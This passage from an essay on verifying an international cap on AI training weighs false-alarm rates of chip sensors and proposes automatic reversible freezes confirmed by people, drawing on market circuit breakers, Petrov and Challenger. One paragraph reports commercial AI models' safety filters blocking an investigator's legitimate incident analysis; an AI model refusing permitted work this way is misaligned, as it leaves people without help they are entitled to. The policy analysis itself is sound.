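About 2.4% of alarms are therefore real (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 3.65)). The sensor is right in 99.999% of its checks on honest sites, but real breaches are so rare that most alarms are still false. Automatic penalties would fall on innocent sites about 40 times as often as on guilty ones.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Breaches caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
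|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.65 | 0.09 | 2.4% |
| Sensor ten times less prone to false alarms | 0.37 | 0.09 | 20% |
| One check a week | 0.52 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Two independent sensors, either can raise the alarm | 7.3 | 0.099 | 1.3% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 0.00004 | 0.081 | over 99.9% |
| Both must agree, but 1% of false alarms affect both | 0.037 | 0.081 | 69% |

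Checking once a week reduces false alarms but may let a breach run for days. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. This catches more breaches, but if any one method can trigger a penalty, it also adds false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but most of that benefit is lost if both fail for the same reason, such as a bad software update.

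Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review would need years of research, so nobody knows their real error rates. A defender of irreversible penalties could also accept the 2.4% figure and argue that letting a real breach go unpunished is much worse than punishing an innocent site. On these figures, it would have to be more than about 41 times as bad for the penalty to be worthwhile. A breach that lets one bloc dominate the other might be that bad. But the comparison has to include the chance that a false penalty starts a race, and it holds only if nobody has time to find out whether the alarm is real.

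### Pausing the market

Stock exchanges can give people time to intervene by pausing trading. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9%. During the fall, an automatic safeguard paused trading in a major S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose, which suggests that even a very short pause can matter when machines do most of the trading.

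After the market closed, officials at the exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The automatic rule detects only that the price has moved unusually. During the pause, traders can check whether there is a reason for the price, and officials can still reverse bad trades later.

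### The night of 26 September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon after, four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would use hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches. Petrov could judge that an attack with only five missiles was implausible, which a sensor built to detect flashes could not do.

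Petrov's decision is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. He later said that he had never been certain, and he thought colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. If one had, superiors might still have caught the mistake, since Petrov's post did not have the power to launch anything. An agreement that relies on people should not depend on who is on shift.

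### Automatic pauses and human decisions

These cases suggest that a machine could take the first step immediately if people can reverse it, but that any lasting step would need their confirmation. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every user equally and predictably from discretionary mechanisms that let somebody restrict particular devices. The reversible step would follow such rules, and the lasting step would be discretionary.

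The two blocs might arrange this as follows. Nobody has published this exact design.

1. An alarm makes the chips at one site save the state of the training run and stop. Both governments receive the alarm at the same moment.
2. Inspectors named in advance get access to that site's records within 24 hours.
3. After 72 hours the site resumes work unless both governments, or an arbiter they have agreed on, confirm a longer freeze.
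4. Only people can order a lasting penalty, such as destroying chips or forfeiting a deposit.

At 3.65 false alarms a year, the sites would together lose about 263 of 8.76 million hours of work. A mistaken freeze does limited harm because somebody can end it, as with the lock on solar panels in Uganda. Time locks on blockchains work in the opposite way, delaying a change that may be needed urgently.

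Permission to exceed the cap should not be automatic, because nobody can take back what a government has learned from a model it should not have trained. People also have more time to decide here, since training a very large model usually takes weeks or months and a day spent collecting signatures adds little delay.

The same division could help as the rules age. The cap could fall by about 23% every three months, which amounts to halving every eight months, unless the governments vote to hold it. If the cut proves too deep, they can raise the cap again. Letting the rules expire would also force a decision, but it would give either side a veto over everyone's chips.

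### Habit, delay and pressure

Critics doubt that the people in such a procedure would exercise any judgement. OpenAI's staff looked at the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, which was probably the usual response and usually the correct one. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for a target in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of a 2.4% alarm missed 30% of real breaches, the share of breaches both detected and confirmed would drop from 90% to 63%.

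People can also approve too readily. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A review for the US defence department found that operators had been trained to trust the system's software. Airports keep X-ray screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into the images, and realistic test alarms might do the same for reviewers. But test alarms can be mistaken for real ones. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack, and fighter aircraft took off before officers established that no missiles were coming.

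Officials who understand an alarm may still delay. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A 72-hour freeze would have expired long before either decision. If the freeze lasted until both governments agreed to lift it, the accuser could stall instead. The blocs can choose which side gains from delay, but they can't prevent one side from gaining.

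Pressure can change an honest judgement within an hour. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its rocket boosters advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. A government reviewer who had to confirm a freeze on a national AI project might face much stronger pressure.

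These examples are weak evidence of how often human review works, because they come from settings where somebody later established that the decision was wrong. They do suggest that reviewers need protection from their own governments, and that two governments should not rely on a single person's signature.

### When a temporary freeze does harm

Even a temporary freeze can do harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. If all the chips in two blocs carried the same lock, neither bloc would have an alternative to switch to, and a hospital cannot wait 72 hours for a diagnosis. The freeze should therefore cover training and leave finished systems running, if engineers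 can separate the two.

Expecting a freeze can also cause the behaviour the freeze is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the limit was reached, and regulators suspended it. A bloc that expected a freeze might similarly rush to complete a training run.

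A rival might also set off alarms on purpose. If it provoked one alarm a week and each alarm stopped a site for three days, the site would lose more than 40% of its working time. The agreement could limit how often an alarm may freeze the same site, but a bloc planning a real breach could then provoke harmless alarms at its own site until it reached the limit.
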